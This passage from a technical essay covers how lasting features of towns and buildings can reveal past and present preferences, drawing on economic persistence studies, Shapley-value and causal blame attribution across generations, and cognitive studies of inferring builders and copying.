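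*Differences in housing density show that the impact of the 1906 San Francisco fire is still evident today* (Siodla, 2015) reports that the density gap between burned and unburned areas persisted in 1931, 1950 and 2011. Siodla infers from this that redevelopment stayed difficult throughout the century, since the unburned areas would otherwise have caught up. Some caught up when a single large project replaced many old buildings, as at Mission Bay, a former industrial area that the city began to redevelop in 1998.

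Zoning, as well as the difficulty of demolition, may explain such a long delay. *The 1906 San Francisco Fire and the Cost of Zoning* argues that the zoning code of 1921 locked the different densities into place. If so, the gap in 1914 mostly reflects old buildings, while the gap in 2011 partly reflects the law. Using the later gap to estimate how hard houses are to replace would then wrongly attribute the law's effect to the houses.

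### Towns that outlived their advantages

A place can also outlast all its original buildings. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns at portages, where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland around rapids or between rivers. At the falls of the James River, for example, inland tobacco growers unloaded their small boats near where ocean-going ships had to stop. Trade grew there, then financial services, and the settlement became Richmond. Canals, locks and railways made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but the city remained.

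Bleakley and Lin asked whether people still lived at portage sites because of the sites' history or because of other natural advantages. They compared these sites with other places in the same river basins that had similar land and climate. In the south-eastern United States, they found a town or city almost everywhere that a river crosses the fall line, a geological boundary that usually marks the last rapids before the sea. Sites with a larger river basin upstream, which would once have brought them more trade, are more densely populated today. The towns reached their present density relative to other places in the early twentieth century, after portage had become obsolete, and have not been slowly emptying since.

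Old buildings explain little of this. Only a small fraction of today's housing dates from before portage became obsolete, and that fraction is smaller at portage sites than elsewhere in the sample. Housing density and prices there are similar to those in other places with as many people. Bleakley and Lin therefore favour coordination as the explanation. People want to live near other people and the jobs they bring, but may not care much where, so newcomers choose an existing town because they expect others to be there. Bleakley and Lin cannot rule out some large, long-lasting investment that they did not measure.

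On this account, Americans in these towns like living near other people, and the rapids determined where they did so. Someone inferring preferences from a map of the towns could easily conclude that they like living beside rapids. A model of individual choices would need a feature for how many other people live nearby. Without it, the model would attribute the value of having neighbors to the location itself.

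In *Vestiges of Transit* (2019), Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz found a similar pattern within one urban area. Streetcars dominated public transport in Los Angeles County from the 1890s to the early 1910s and had disappeared by 1963. Land near the old lines is still more densely developed, and the difference has not faded since the streetcars stopped. Brooks and Lutz attribute this to zoning and to the tendency of homes and businesses to cluster, each of which reinforces the other. However, streetcar companies favoured land that they expected to develop, so some of it might have become dense without streetcars.

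### Four reasons why things stay as they are

The fire and transport studies suggest that a lasting feature can have at least four explanations, which have different implications for what people want.

| Reason for persistence | Evidence that would support it | What it implies about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Existing structures are costly to replace | Owners build something else after a fire or collapse | People prefer keeping the feature to paying for its replacement |
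| People coordinate on an existing place or pattern | The pattern continues after the original structures have gone | People value being near others, and perhaps not the particular place |
| Regulation prevents change | The pattern changes when the rules do, or stops at a zoning boundary | Somebody with authority once wanted the rule |
| People still want the feature | They choose it again when they could easily choose otherwise | The feature itself has a positive weight |

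The explanations can apply one after another. Tall buildings might first line a streetcar route because people wanted to live near the stops, then remain because they were expensive to replace, and later become the only buildings the zoning code allows. By then some residents will like them, because they grew up there or because they already enjoyed busy streets when they moved in. A snapshot would look the same at every stage, which is the problem of equifinality again.

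Japanese cities destroyed by Allied bombing quickly returned to their pre-war population trends, according to a study by Davis and Weinstein (2002) that Bleakley and Lin cite. The first explanation fails here because the old buildings were gone, but either natural advantages or a shared expectation that everyone would return could explain the recovery. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages differ more between sites in Japan than in the comparatively flat regions they studied.

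### Houses that nobody would build today

Cities that decline without a disaster show how durable buildings keep people in place. In *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005), Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko compared changes in population with house prices and construction costs to explain why American cities that lost their industries didn't lose their people as quickly. When demand for a city rises, developers build and the population grows. When demand falls, the houses remain and become cheap, which leads people to stay or move in. Cities therefore grow faster than they shrink, and falling demand reduces prices more than population.

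Suppose a house in a declining city would cost $150,000 to build but sells for $80,000. No developer would build another one, but nobody would demolish this one. If the city loses 1 percent of such houses a year, half will still be standing after 69 years. The number of houses therefore mostly reflects what people wanted when the city was prosperous.

Prices make this evidence much more precise. The house alone shows only that its owners prefer keeping it to paying for its demolition. The two prices also show that somebody would pay $80,000 for it and that nobody would pay $150,000 for a new one on the same street. But the buyer may like the house, or may have found nothing else for $80,000. Glaeser and Gyourko find that cheap housing attracts people with less education and fewer skills to declining cities, which suggests that what people can afford matters a great deal.

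The main difficulty is measuring what a comparable new house would cost. A worn-out house sells for less than a new one even in a thriving city, so some of the $70,000 difference reflects wear rather than falling demand. If wear accounts for $30,000, only the remaining $40,000 is evidence that people want this kind of place less than they used to.

### The dispute over persistence studies

Research connecting the distant past to the present has grown quickly, and some economists doubt much of it. The best-known criticism is Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, income, religion and much else, so treating a hundred towns as a hundred independent pieces of evidence overstates how certain the results are.

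For example, suppose we study 100 towns in ten valleys, with ten towns in each. The historical cause we are interested in is the same throughout each valley, and the unexplained differences between towns have a correlation of 0.8 within a valley. The true uncertainty is then larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(10-1)\times0.8}\approx2.9.$$

The 100 towns provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones. An effect that seemed to be a convincing four times its standard error is therefore only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

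Kelly tested more than two dozen published studies by replacing their historical variables with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the present at least as well as the real history did. Historical variables could also appear to explain unrelated, invented outcomes.

Hans-Joachim Voth defends the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2021). The defenders rightly point out that smooth noise can imitate many real patterns. If it fits as well as a region's history, we can't tell the two apart from the data, but the history may still be the true cause. The objection about noise is also weaker when a study compares places on either side of a sharp boundary, because smooth regional differences hardly change across a street. Evidence about mechanisms helps too, since smooth noise would not explain why land values in Boston rose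 after the great fire but not after fires in single buildings.

Hornbeck and Keniston checked their results by allowing nearby plots to have correlated errors, with the correlation fading to zero at cutoff distances from 250 to 1,750 feet. The estimated effect on building values in 1882 is 0.509 on the logarithmic scale, and its standard error stays between 0.045 and 0.064, so correlation over these distances can't explain the effect. Land in the burned area appears to be about 13 percent less valuable in 1894, but this result is less robust, because its standard error roughly doubles at some cutoffs, where the difference could be due to chance.

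Even with such a correction, the evidence comes from a single fire. All of Boston's burned plots lie in one part of the city, so anything else that happened there after 1872 could look like an effect of the fire. Adjusting for location therefore matters more than the choice of standard error. Bleakley and Lin's study is stronger in this respect because it covers many rivers.

### Setting durability and removal costs

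Estimates like these could replace some of the invented numbers in a many-builder model. The easiest to estimate is the combined rate at which structures disappear and owners replace them. In Boston, the gap in log building values between burned plots and all unburned plots fell from 0.509 in 1882 to 0.399 in 1894. If the gap shrank only because owners on unburned land gradually replaced their old buildings, its decline gives that combined rate. At that rate, the gap would halve every 34 years, and 54 percent of it would remain after a thirty-year generation.

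The other comparisons give very different estimates. In the comparison with nearby plots, the gap would halve in 15 years, and 24 percent of it would remain after a generation. With all the adjustments for location and services, it would halve in four years. In the comparison with distant plots, it was still growing. Two dates are also too few to show that the gap shrinks at a steady rate. We should therefore run the model with the whole range of rates.

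None of these figures can be used as the durability term, which assumes that nobody acts. If engineers estimated that 95 percent of the old buildings would have lasted another thirty years, a survival rate of 54 percent would mean that owners chose to keep about 57 percent of those still sound. The durability term should then be 95 percent, and the 57 percent would be evidence about what owners wanted and what replacement cost them.

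We can estimate the cost of removal by comparing choices on cleared and occupied land. Suppose owners put flats on 80 percent of cleared plots and on 30 percent of plots where a house still stood. Under the Boltzmann rule, the difference in value between flats and the alternative is the logarithm of the odds, so the house reduced the advantage of flats by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx2.23.$$

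This number combines what the house was still worth with the cost of removing it. If the house was worth 1.5, as rents suggest, removing it cost about 0.73. But if owners in the burned area also expected better neighbours, and this added 1 to the value of flats there, the house and its removal account for only 1.23. That is less than the estimated worth of the house alone, so the removal cost would have to be negative, and at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Fires in single buildings would give a better estimate, since they clear a plot without changing the rest of the street.

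Even with good values for both terms, we would still have to infer preferences from prices and land use. A family that moves from a house to a flat because rents have doubled may want the same things as before. Builders also respond to what people can pay. If a family with an income of 500 would give up a tenth of it to live on a certain plot, it can bid 50. A family with an income of 5,000 can bid 100 by giving up a fiftieth. The second family gets the plot, and what is built there is poor evidence of how much the first family wanted to live there.

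## Crediting each feature to its builders

Suppose the family that wins a plot pays for a stone house. Masons build it, tenants patch the roof for the next century, and the present owner has never thought of pulling it down. All of them help explain why the house is there, but the masons may not have liked it and the owner may never have done any work on it. Asking who is responsible for a feature therefore combines four questions: who paid for it, who built it, who maintained it, and who left it in place. A many-builder model needs a different calculation for each.

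| Question | What to calculate for each generation |
|---|---|
| Who made it? | The probability that today's feature first appeared in that generation's time |
| Who wanted it? | The probability that the generation put a positive weight on it |
| Who kept it up? | The probability that the generation worked on it, and how much that work reduced the risk of losing it |
| Who merely did not remove it? | The probability that the generation inherited it, could have removed it and did nothing |

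The answers can differ a lot. In the two-generation example of the undated wall, with a persistence rate of 0.9, the first generation built the wall with probability 0.81 and liked walls with probability 0.85. The second generation built it with probability only 0.19, but liked walls with probability 0.86. (The procedure for dividing credit below, and all numerical examples without a named study, are our own constructions and not published results.)

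### Features that nobody was aiming for

Some features are by-products of people wanting something else. In eighteenth-century England, owners paid more tax on houses with more windows, so some bricked windows up. This is evidence that they wanted to pay less tax, not that they liked dark rooms.

We can test whether a feature was a by-product by setting its weight to zero in a generation's reward, leaving the other weights alone and recomputing the policy. If the generation would still have made the feature about as often, then its desire for the feature had little to do with why the feature exists.

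Suppose brickmakers dig a clay pit, which fills with water and becomes a pond. The clay is worth 3 more than the effort of digging, and the brickmakers value a pond at 2. By the Boltzmann rule, they dig with probability 0.993. If they did not care about ponds, they would still dig with probability 0.953, so the pond is almost entirely a by-product even though they like it. Now suppose the clay is poor, worth 1 less than the effort of digging. They would then dig with probability 0.73 if they valued the pond and 0.27 if they did not, so the pond would be a large part of the reason for digging.

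This test assumes that we already know the reward. When we don't, the best evidence is a detail that serves one aim and not the other. A gentle ramp down to the water helps cattle drink but does nothing for a clay digger. If people who want a pond add a ramp with probability 0.6, and others do so with probability 0.05, finding a ramp multiplies the odds that the builders wanted a pond by 12. When the clay is good, the pit alone multiplies those odds by only 1.04.

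RLSP made this kind of mistake when it inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since the missing battery was a by-product of running the train.

### Dividing the credit

Many features need the work of more than one generation. If one generation builds a roof and the next repairs it, neither deserves all the credit, so we need a rule for dividing it.

1. Start with the probability of each possible history, which the forward and backward passes already provide.
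2. For each history, choose a *baseline* for every generation, meaning what we imagine it doing instead of what it did.
3. For every group of generations $S$, calculate $v(S)$, the probability that the feature would exist today if the members of $S$ had acted as they did and all the others had followed their baselines.
4. Divide the result among the generations with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing what several people produced together.
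5. Average the shares over the histories, weighting each history by its probability.

The Shapley value imagines the generations joining one at a time and records how much each adds when it joins. It then averages over all possible orders of joining. For $n$ generations, the share of generation $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The order of joining is a way of being fair to people whose contributions depend on one another, and is unrelated to dates.

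Suppose one generation builds a wall and the next maintains it. Without maintenance, the wall falls with probability 0.5. For now, each generation's baseline is to do nothing. If the first generation doesn't build the wall, the value is 0 whatever the second does. Building alone gives 0.5, and building and maintenance together give 1.

If the first generation joins first, it adds 0.5 and the second adds the other 0.5. If the second joins first, it adds nothing, and the first then adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives the first generation 0.75 of the credit and the second 0.25.

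For a wall with one builder and $k$ later generations that all maintained it, the builder's share is

$$\phi_{\text{builder}}=\frac{1+s+s^2+\dots+s^k}{k+1},$$

where $s$ is the durability. After nine generations of maintenance, the builder of a wall with durability 0.5 has only 20 percent of the credit, and each maintaining generation has about 9 percent. With durability 0.99, the builder still has 96 percent. Fragile things belong largely to the people who looked after them.

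The shares add up to the difference between what happened and what would have happened if everyone had followed the baseline. If a wood had a 0.4 probability of growing on a hillside without help, the generations that planted and protected it share the remaining 0.6.

The calculation has to cover every group of generations, which is 256 groups for eight generations and about a billion for thirty. For long histories, we can sample random orders in which the generations join and average over those.

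### The choice of baseline

The split of 0.75 and 0.25 depends on the second generation's alternative being to do nothing. If its alternative were to demolish the wall, building alone would be worth 0, because the second generation would then tear the wall down. Each generation would add 1 if it joined last and 0 if it joined first, so each would get 0.5.

Another possible baseline is what people in that position usually did. If 60 percent of generations in the district maintained their walls and the rest neglected them, the wall would have survived under an average successor with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The builders then get 0.9 of the credit, and the actual successors get 0.1 for doing slightly better than average.

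For the undated wall, the baseline even determines which generation gets more credit. The wall never falls down by itself, so if the baseline is inaction, a second generation that inherited it and left it alone gets no credit. Averaged over the possible histories, the first generation then gets 0.81 of the credit and the second gets 0.19. If the baseline is demolition, the shares are 0.40 and 0.60.

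The baseline can't be calculated, so anyone who reports a share of credit has to say which one they used and why. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline if we want to credit people for their work. Demolition makes sense if it was a real possibility, for example because a developer offered to clear the site and the owners refused. But if nobody considered demolition, that baseline gives a share of the credit for a wall to every passer-by who could have knocked it down. The district's usual behaviour is a better baseline for finding out what was distinctive about one generation, though it gives little credit to people who did their duty when everyone else did too.

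We also have to decide whether other generations would have acted differently if one had not contributed. So far, we have assumed that the second generation maintained the wall or did nothing, whatever the first did. Suppose instead that it liked walls and would have built one with probability 0.88 if it had found none. If we count this as part of its contribution, its value without the first generation is 0.88. Both generations' actual actions stay the same, but the first's share falls from 0.75 to 0.31 and the second's rises from 0.25 to 0.69.

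### Which acts count as causes

Computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in settings where several agents act in turn. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, begin with the "but-for" test from law, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without that act.

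The test gives strange answers when somebody would otherwise have acted later. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a man's water and always uses a chance if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first chance and the man dies. Without that act, the assassin would have used the second chance, so the first poisoning alone fails the test. The pair of acts that passes is poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time, and it seems odd to call the latter a cause of death.

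Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a widely used repair, a test that lets us hold other acts fixed as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that the assassin did nothing at the second chance, the first poisoning counts as a cause, as it should.

Triantafyllou and his co-authors show that this repair fails in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the water or the wine. The assassin watches him and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl test. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have switched to the water.

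Their own definition also depends on the information each agent acted on. It starts from a minimal set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. An act in that set counts as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. The others are only background conditions.

Suppose a father builds a durable wall, and his son would have built one if his father had not. The father's building is the cause of the wall. The son's failure to build is a background condition, because he actually faced a wall but would have faced an empty plot in the imagined world where his father did not build.

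An older rule by Hana Chockler and Halpern turns causes into degrees of responsibility by dividing the number of the agent's own acts in the cause by the total number of changes needed. For the wall, this gives the father ½ and the son 0. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees need not add up to 1. With doing nothing as the baseline, Shapley gives the father all the credit for the wall if we hold the son's actions fixed, and half if we count the son's readiness to build.

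Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, an agent can also reduce its responsibility by being more determined to do harm. The assassin with two chances has responsibility ½, whereas one who would have tried only once has responsibility 1. Triantafyllou and his co-authors remove this advantage by leaving an agent's own background conditions out of the total.

They tested the definitions on 250 simulated rounds of a card game between two teams of two, using decks of four to eight cards. In half of the six-card games, the Halpern–Pearl test misclassified at least two of one team's 12 choices, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. In the most extreme games, correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 to 112 percent, depending on the measure. The method assumes that we know every agent's policy and every chance event, which is far more than we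 know about the builders of a wall.

#### Effects through people and effects through the world

What early builders made can affect the present both by lasting and by changing what later people do. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these two effects. In one of their test cases, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at the tenth step, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. The later decisions of the clinician and the assistant account for 45.6 percent of that effect, and changes in the patient's condition for the other 54.4 percent.

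We can do the same for the wall that one generation builds and the next maintains, assuming that the successors would have done nothing if they had found an empty plot. Without the builders there would be no wall, so their total effect is 1. If the wall were there but the successors behaved as they would have on an empty plot, nobody would maintain it and it would stand with probability 0.5. Half of the builders' effect therefore came from giving their successors something to maintain, and the other half from the wall's own strength. In general, for a structure with durability $s$, the share that comes from the successors' maintenance is $1-s$, which is 80 percent for the thatched roof with durability 0.2.

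The result depends on the order of the comparison. If we measured the physical effect by removing the wall while the successors kept "maintaining" it, we would get 1, and the two parts would add up to 1.5. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the physical part with later agents behaving as they would have after the alternative action. They then use the Shapley value to divide the part that occurs through people's actions among the individual agents.

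They also point out that data alone cannot determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose half of all brick walls and half of all timber fences survive a century. A brick wall survived, and we ask whether a fence on the same spot would have. If storms destroy both or neither, it certainly would have. If the two fail independently, the probability is 0.5. Both accounts fit the same survival rates, so we have to assume something about how chance works. For old structures, an engineer may be able to say which account is more plausible.

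### Where the measures disagree

The most direct comparison of ways to divide responsibility is *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), which covers the Shapley value and four other measures. The paper is about blame for a team's poor performance, so its baseline is the best that the agents could have done.

- The *Banzhaf index* also averages what an agent adds to each group of others, but gives every group the same weight.
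- *Marginal contribution* is what an agent could have gained by changing its behaviour alone.
- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have put right by itself.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, takes what each group could have put right and splits it equally among the members who matter, then averages over the groups.

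In one of their experiments, some minimum number of four agents had to choose the right action, but all four chose the wrong one, like four families who fail to drain a marsh. The table shows the total blame under each measure if the failure caused a loss of 1 unit. We calculated the figures from the definitions, and they fit the pattern in the experiment's results.

| Families needed | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
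|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution, which credits builders by removing one at a time and seeing what changes, is a poor method on its own. If any one family could have drained the marsh, each gets the full blame, and if two were needed, nobody gets any.

The Shapley value always distributes exactly the right total, but it can assign extra blame to an agent for sensible precautions against a partner's mistakes. In a gridworld test, one agent steered and the other could overrule it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent did not get its lowest Shapley blame when it responded as well as possible to its partner's actual mistakes, because the calculation also includes a case where the partner has already improved and the precautions look wasteful.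 By the same logic, a generation that dug extra drains because its ancestors left a weak river wall would lose credit for digging them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no measure can at once distribute exactly the total loss, treat equal contributors equally, leave out agents who make no difference, and never blame an agent more for performing better. For crediting builders, distributing the right total seems more useful than rewarding good performance, since nobody can change how dead people behave. That favours the Shapley value. The case for it would be weaker for living owners, who might respond to how we assign the credit.

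Assigning blame is harder when we are uncertain about what the agents did. Using a single best estimate of their policies typically blamed some agent too much. A more cautious rule gives each agent the smallest blame it would have under any plausible policy. This never blames anyone too much, but it distributes less blame as uncertainty grows. Applied to the undated wall, it would give neither generation any credit, because each might have done nothing. Averaging over histories is more informative, but 0.81 doesn't mean that the first generation built 81 percent of the wall.

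*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) introduces a faster search for causes and uses probabilities for chance events that nobody observed. When the method could not infer those events exactly, even unlimited computation sometimes could not produce a good approximation of the ideal attribution.

### How people reconstruct unseen builders

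People assign this kind of credit every day. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), they infer from a scene that someone was there, what that person did, and why. Orderly arrangements usually suggest a person, but this effect can disappear or reverse when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order.

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger tested the reconstruction step with drawings of rooms where someone had dropped cookie crumbs. In the first experiment, 40 people looked at 23 rooms, each with one pile of crumbs, and judged which door the person had used and which corner they were heading for. A model that reconstructs efficient paths through the crumbs correlated at 0.94 with the average judgements. A regression that used distances and the number of doors correlated at only 0.49 with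 the judgements about corners, even though the researchers had trained it on participants' answers.

In the second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners in their drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements, which supports the idea that people imagined whole paths.

The third experiment is closest to the problem of crediting builders. Another 40 people saw 15 rooms, each with two piles of crumbs, and judged whether one person or two had been there. The model compares how well one path through both piles explains the scene with how well two separate paths do. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.76 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91), a weaker and much less certain fit than for inferring people's goals. Lopez-Brau and colleagues set the prior so that one person and two were equally likely, but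 note that in real places it should reflect how often people share a space. For a barn with two styles of masonry, the prior would depend on how often families extended their own barns and how often they took over somebody else's.

People can also infer what happened from who was blamed. In *Who went fishing?*, Davis, Allen and colleagues told 50 people how much each of three fishermen was to blame for a poor outcome and asked them to fill in missing facts, such as who had gone fishing. Their model of blame combines what each person should have done with how close that person's choice came to changing the outcome. When these implied different answers, participants mostly relied on what each person should have done. If a village chronicler blames the miller for a flood, we may therefore learn what the chronicler thought a miller ought to do, as well as what the miller did.

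### Copied features

When two neighbouring farms have the same round barn, we need to know whether one family copied the other, because a copied feature is weaker evidence of a family's preferences than an independent choice is.

Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner, in *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, give a formula for telling these cases apart. Let $p$ be the probability of copying before we see the designs, $e$ the chance that a copier ends up with a different design, and $R$ the number of designs that would work. If the two designs match,

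$$P(\text{copied}\mid\text{same})=\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e)+(1-p)/R}.$$

With $p=0.3$, $e=0.05$ and ten workable designs, the probability that two matching barns resulted from copying is 80 percent. If only one design works, the probability is 29 percent, slightly below the initial 30 percent, because builders would have used that design even without copying.

Hurwitz and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 108 adults pairs of tools that two characters had supposedly built to press a button inside a puzzle box. Each tool consisted of a handle and a rod, and the builders had either two or ten of each to choose from. Every rod fitted one of the two boxes, but only a star-shaped rod fitted the other. Each participant judged four of the 24 cases.

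When every rod worked and the tools were identical, 33 percent of participants inferred copying if there had been two rods and two handles to choose from, and 83 percent did if there had been ten of each. Matching rods led 53 percent to infer copying when every rod worked, and 22 percent when only the star-shaped one did. The full model explained 75 percent of the variation between cases. On BIC, a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, a model did 35 points worse than the full model if it ignored which rods worked, 467 points worse if it ignored the number of available parts, and 491 points worse if it ignored both. Participants gave matching rods more weight than matching handles even when every part worked, which the model did not predict.

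In an earlier experiment, reported in *Intuitive archeology*, Schachner, Brady and colleagues asked 48 students whether the builders of two toy train tracks had copied each other. For identical tracks, the students inferred copying 84 percent of the time when the route was long and roundabout, but only 32 percent when it was as short as possible. When a barrier made a roundabout route the shortest one available, the figure for the same track fell from 83 to 56 percent. A model that took efficiency into account explained 93 percent of the variation between cases, compared with 69 percent for similarity alone.

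Children make similar allowances. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues found that 52 children aged seven to nine inferred copying less often when tracks were efficient. Another 160 children, aged four and five, inferred copying less often when only one tool could solve the puzzle.

The researchers chose the matching designs, so these studies show how people judge copying but not how often they are right. Real builders can also share expectations, such as that a farmyard should be square. Unless we reduced $R$ in the formula to allow for this, we would mistake the resulting similarity for copying.

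Copying matters most when we count many similar features as separate evidence. Suppose families who like round barns build one with probability 0.8 when they choose for themselves, and other families do so with probability 0.2. Ten independent round barns would then favour a shared liking for them by about a million to one. If every family after the first copied its neighbour 70 percent of the time, regardless of its own taste, the same ten barns would favour it by only 27 to one. The true ratio is probably in between, because a family that hated round barns would be less willing to copy one.

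### Worlds with complete records

We could test a method on shared creations that have a full history, since nobody can check who built an undated wall. We would hide the history, apply the method to the final state, and compare its answers with the record.

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of its articles. A tool called WikiWho, by Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta, uses these versions to trace each word to the edit that introduced it. If a vandal deletes a paragraph and another editor restores it, WikiWho still credits the original writer. Git, a version-control system for software, also keeps past versions, but its standard "blame" command shows the last change to each line. An engineer who restores a deleted line, or only changes its indentation, therefore appears as its source. Anyone testing a credit method has to decide whether it should identify who made a feature, roughly as WikiWho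 does, or who last worked on it, roughly as Git does.

Reddit's r/place, first held in 2017, is closer to a town. Users shared a canvas of a million pixels, and each could change one pixel at a time, with a wait of several minutes between changes. Communities drew flags and pictures, defended them and painted over their neighbours. Reddit published a record of the changes, which shows who placed a pixel, who restored it and when it was overwritten.

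Suppose Ann places a red pixel in a flag, a rival paints it blue, and Carl makes it red again. If Carl would have placed a red pixel there anyway, he gets all the credit, because without him the pixel would be blue whatever Ann had done. If he was only restoring the red he remembered, he would not have chosen it without Ann, so each gets half. The record of changes is the same in both cases, so even a complete history doesn't determine how to divide the credit.

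These worlds also make the test easier than a village would. A pixel never weathers, so it changes only when somebody changes it, and restoring a deleted paragraph takes a few clicks, whereas rebuilding a barn takes months. A method that failed on r/place would therefore be unlikely to work on a street, and one that succeeded would still have to account for decay and the cost of demolition. The logs record who made each change but rarely who wanted it. To find that out, we would need the plans that communities posted before they painted, the explanations that editors attach to their changes, or answers from the users themselves.

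## Estimating what living people want

We can ask the people who live beside an inherited wall what they think of it, which we can't do with its builders. But a system that looks after a whole town can't ask about everything in it, so it needs an estimate for each feature and a way to decide which questions are worth asking. In a many-builder model, the living are simply the last generation. We use the drift model to carry earlier generations' rewards forward, which gives us a prior for the living. Then we update that prior with whatever the living have built, repaired, altered or removed. (Calculations without a named study are again our own illustrations.)

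### From past rewards to present ones

If we know the state $h$ that the living inherited, and $E$ is the rest of the evidence about earlier generations, the estimate is

$$p(\theta_n\mid s_0,h,E)\ \propto\ q_n(s_0\mid h;\theta_n)\ \sum_{\theta_{n-1}}p(\theta_n\mid\theta_{n-1},h)\;p(\theta_{n-1}\mid h,E).$$

The sum is what the past suggests about the living, and $q_n$, as before, accounts for what they have done themselves.

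Suppose records show that the first generation built the wall in our two-generation example, so we can be 95 percent sure that they liked walls. With a persistence rate of 0.9, the second generation likes walls with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The second generation kept the wall, which multiplies the odds by only 1.13 and raises the probability to the 0.87 we found earlier. If the two generations' attitudes are independent, the prior is 0.5 and the same update gives the earlier figure of 0.53. Almost all of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87 comes from our assumption about drift rather than from what the living did.

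The estimate weakens as more generations pass after the wall is built. If each later generation also leaves the wall alone, the probability that the latest one likes it falls from 0.82 for the third generation to 0.78 for the fourth and 0.75 for the fifth, and eventually levels off at 0.65.

An act that takes living people effort can overturn these conclusions. If the second generation pulls the wall down, the probability that it liked walls drops from 0.86 to 0.04.

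Migration also weakens the link with the past. If half the residents moved in from places with no connection to the builders, the prior for a random resident is 0.68 instead of 0.86. The lower figure may also be wrong, because newcomers may have chosen the town for its walls or because they could afford nothing else.

### What the living have done

The table shows how strongly each choice in the wall example bears on whether the people who made it like walls.

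| Choice | Probability if they like walls | Probability if they dislike walls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on an empty plot | 0.8808 | 0.0474 | 19 to 1 for liking |
| Leave the plot empty | 0.1192 | 0.9526 | 8 to 1 against |
| Keep an inherited wall | 0.9991 | 0.8808 | 1.13 to 1 for |
| Remove an inherited wall | 0.0009 | 0.1192 | 131 to 1 against |

Repairs can be as informative as building. Suppose the inherited wall will collapse unless somebody repairs it. The next table varies the cost of repairing this wall and, separately, the cost of removing one that would stand without repair.

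| Cost of the work | Evidence of liking if they repair the wall | Evidence of liking if they don't remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 19 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 75 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

A higher repair cost discourages people who don't want the wall from repairing it, so those who still repair it probably do want it. A higher removal cost makes leaving the wall up weaker evidence that people want it, because it gives those who dislike the wall a reason to leave it alone.

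This holds only if people are free not to repair. If the law imposes a fine worth 3 on owners who let a wall collapse, a repair costing 2 favours the hypothesis that the owner likes the wall by only 2 to 1, instead of 19 to 1. We can also learn about parts of a feature from alterations. A family that cuts a gate through a wall and leaves the rest standing evidently wanted to get through, and may have no strong view about the rest.

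### The pull towards the present state

The gridworld tests showed that a reward inferred from a state tends to favour that state. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. It can conflict with instructions, which usually ask for something to change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants, instead of adding the inferred reward to the one based on her instructions. They are unsure whether a robot should carry out tasks it has only inferred, since it might do those instead of the task Alice gave it.

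Shah's dissertation proposes treating the inferred reward as a prior belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person. This also seems right when the reward is inferred from what many generations built, because a prior can justify leaving something alone without justifying building more of it.

Suppose living people like walls with probability 0.53. Keeping the existing wall is then worth 0.53 × 4 − 0.47 × 1 = 1.7 on average, so the system should keep it. Building a second wall on the empty plot next door subtracts 2 from that average, leaving −0.3, so the system should not build it. The second wall is worth building only if the probability is above 0.6. A model with one fixed reward would give a probability of 0.95, and a system using it would build the second wall.

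### Past wishes as evidence and as claims

So far, the builders' wishes have mattered only because they help us guess what living people want. Some people think they also matter in their own right. We can separate the two ideas by imagining that all the living residents tell us, truthfully and with full information, that they dislike the wall. The builders' wishes would then be useless as evidence of what the residents want, but if those wishes matter in their own right, they would matter as much as before.

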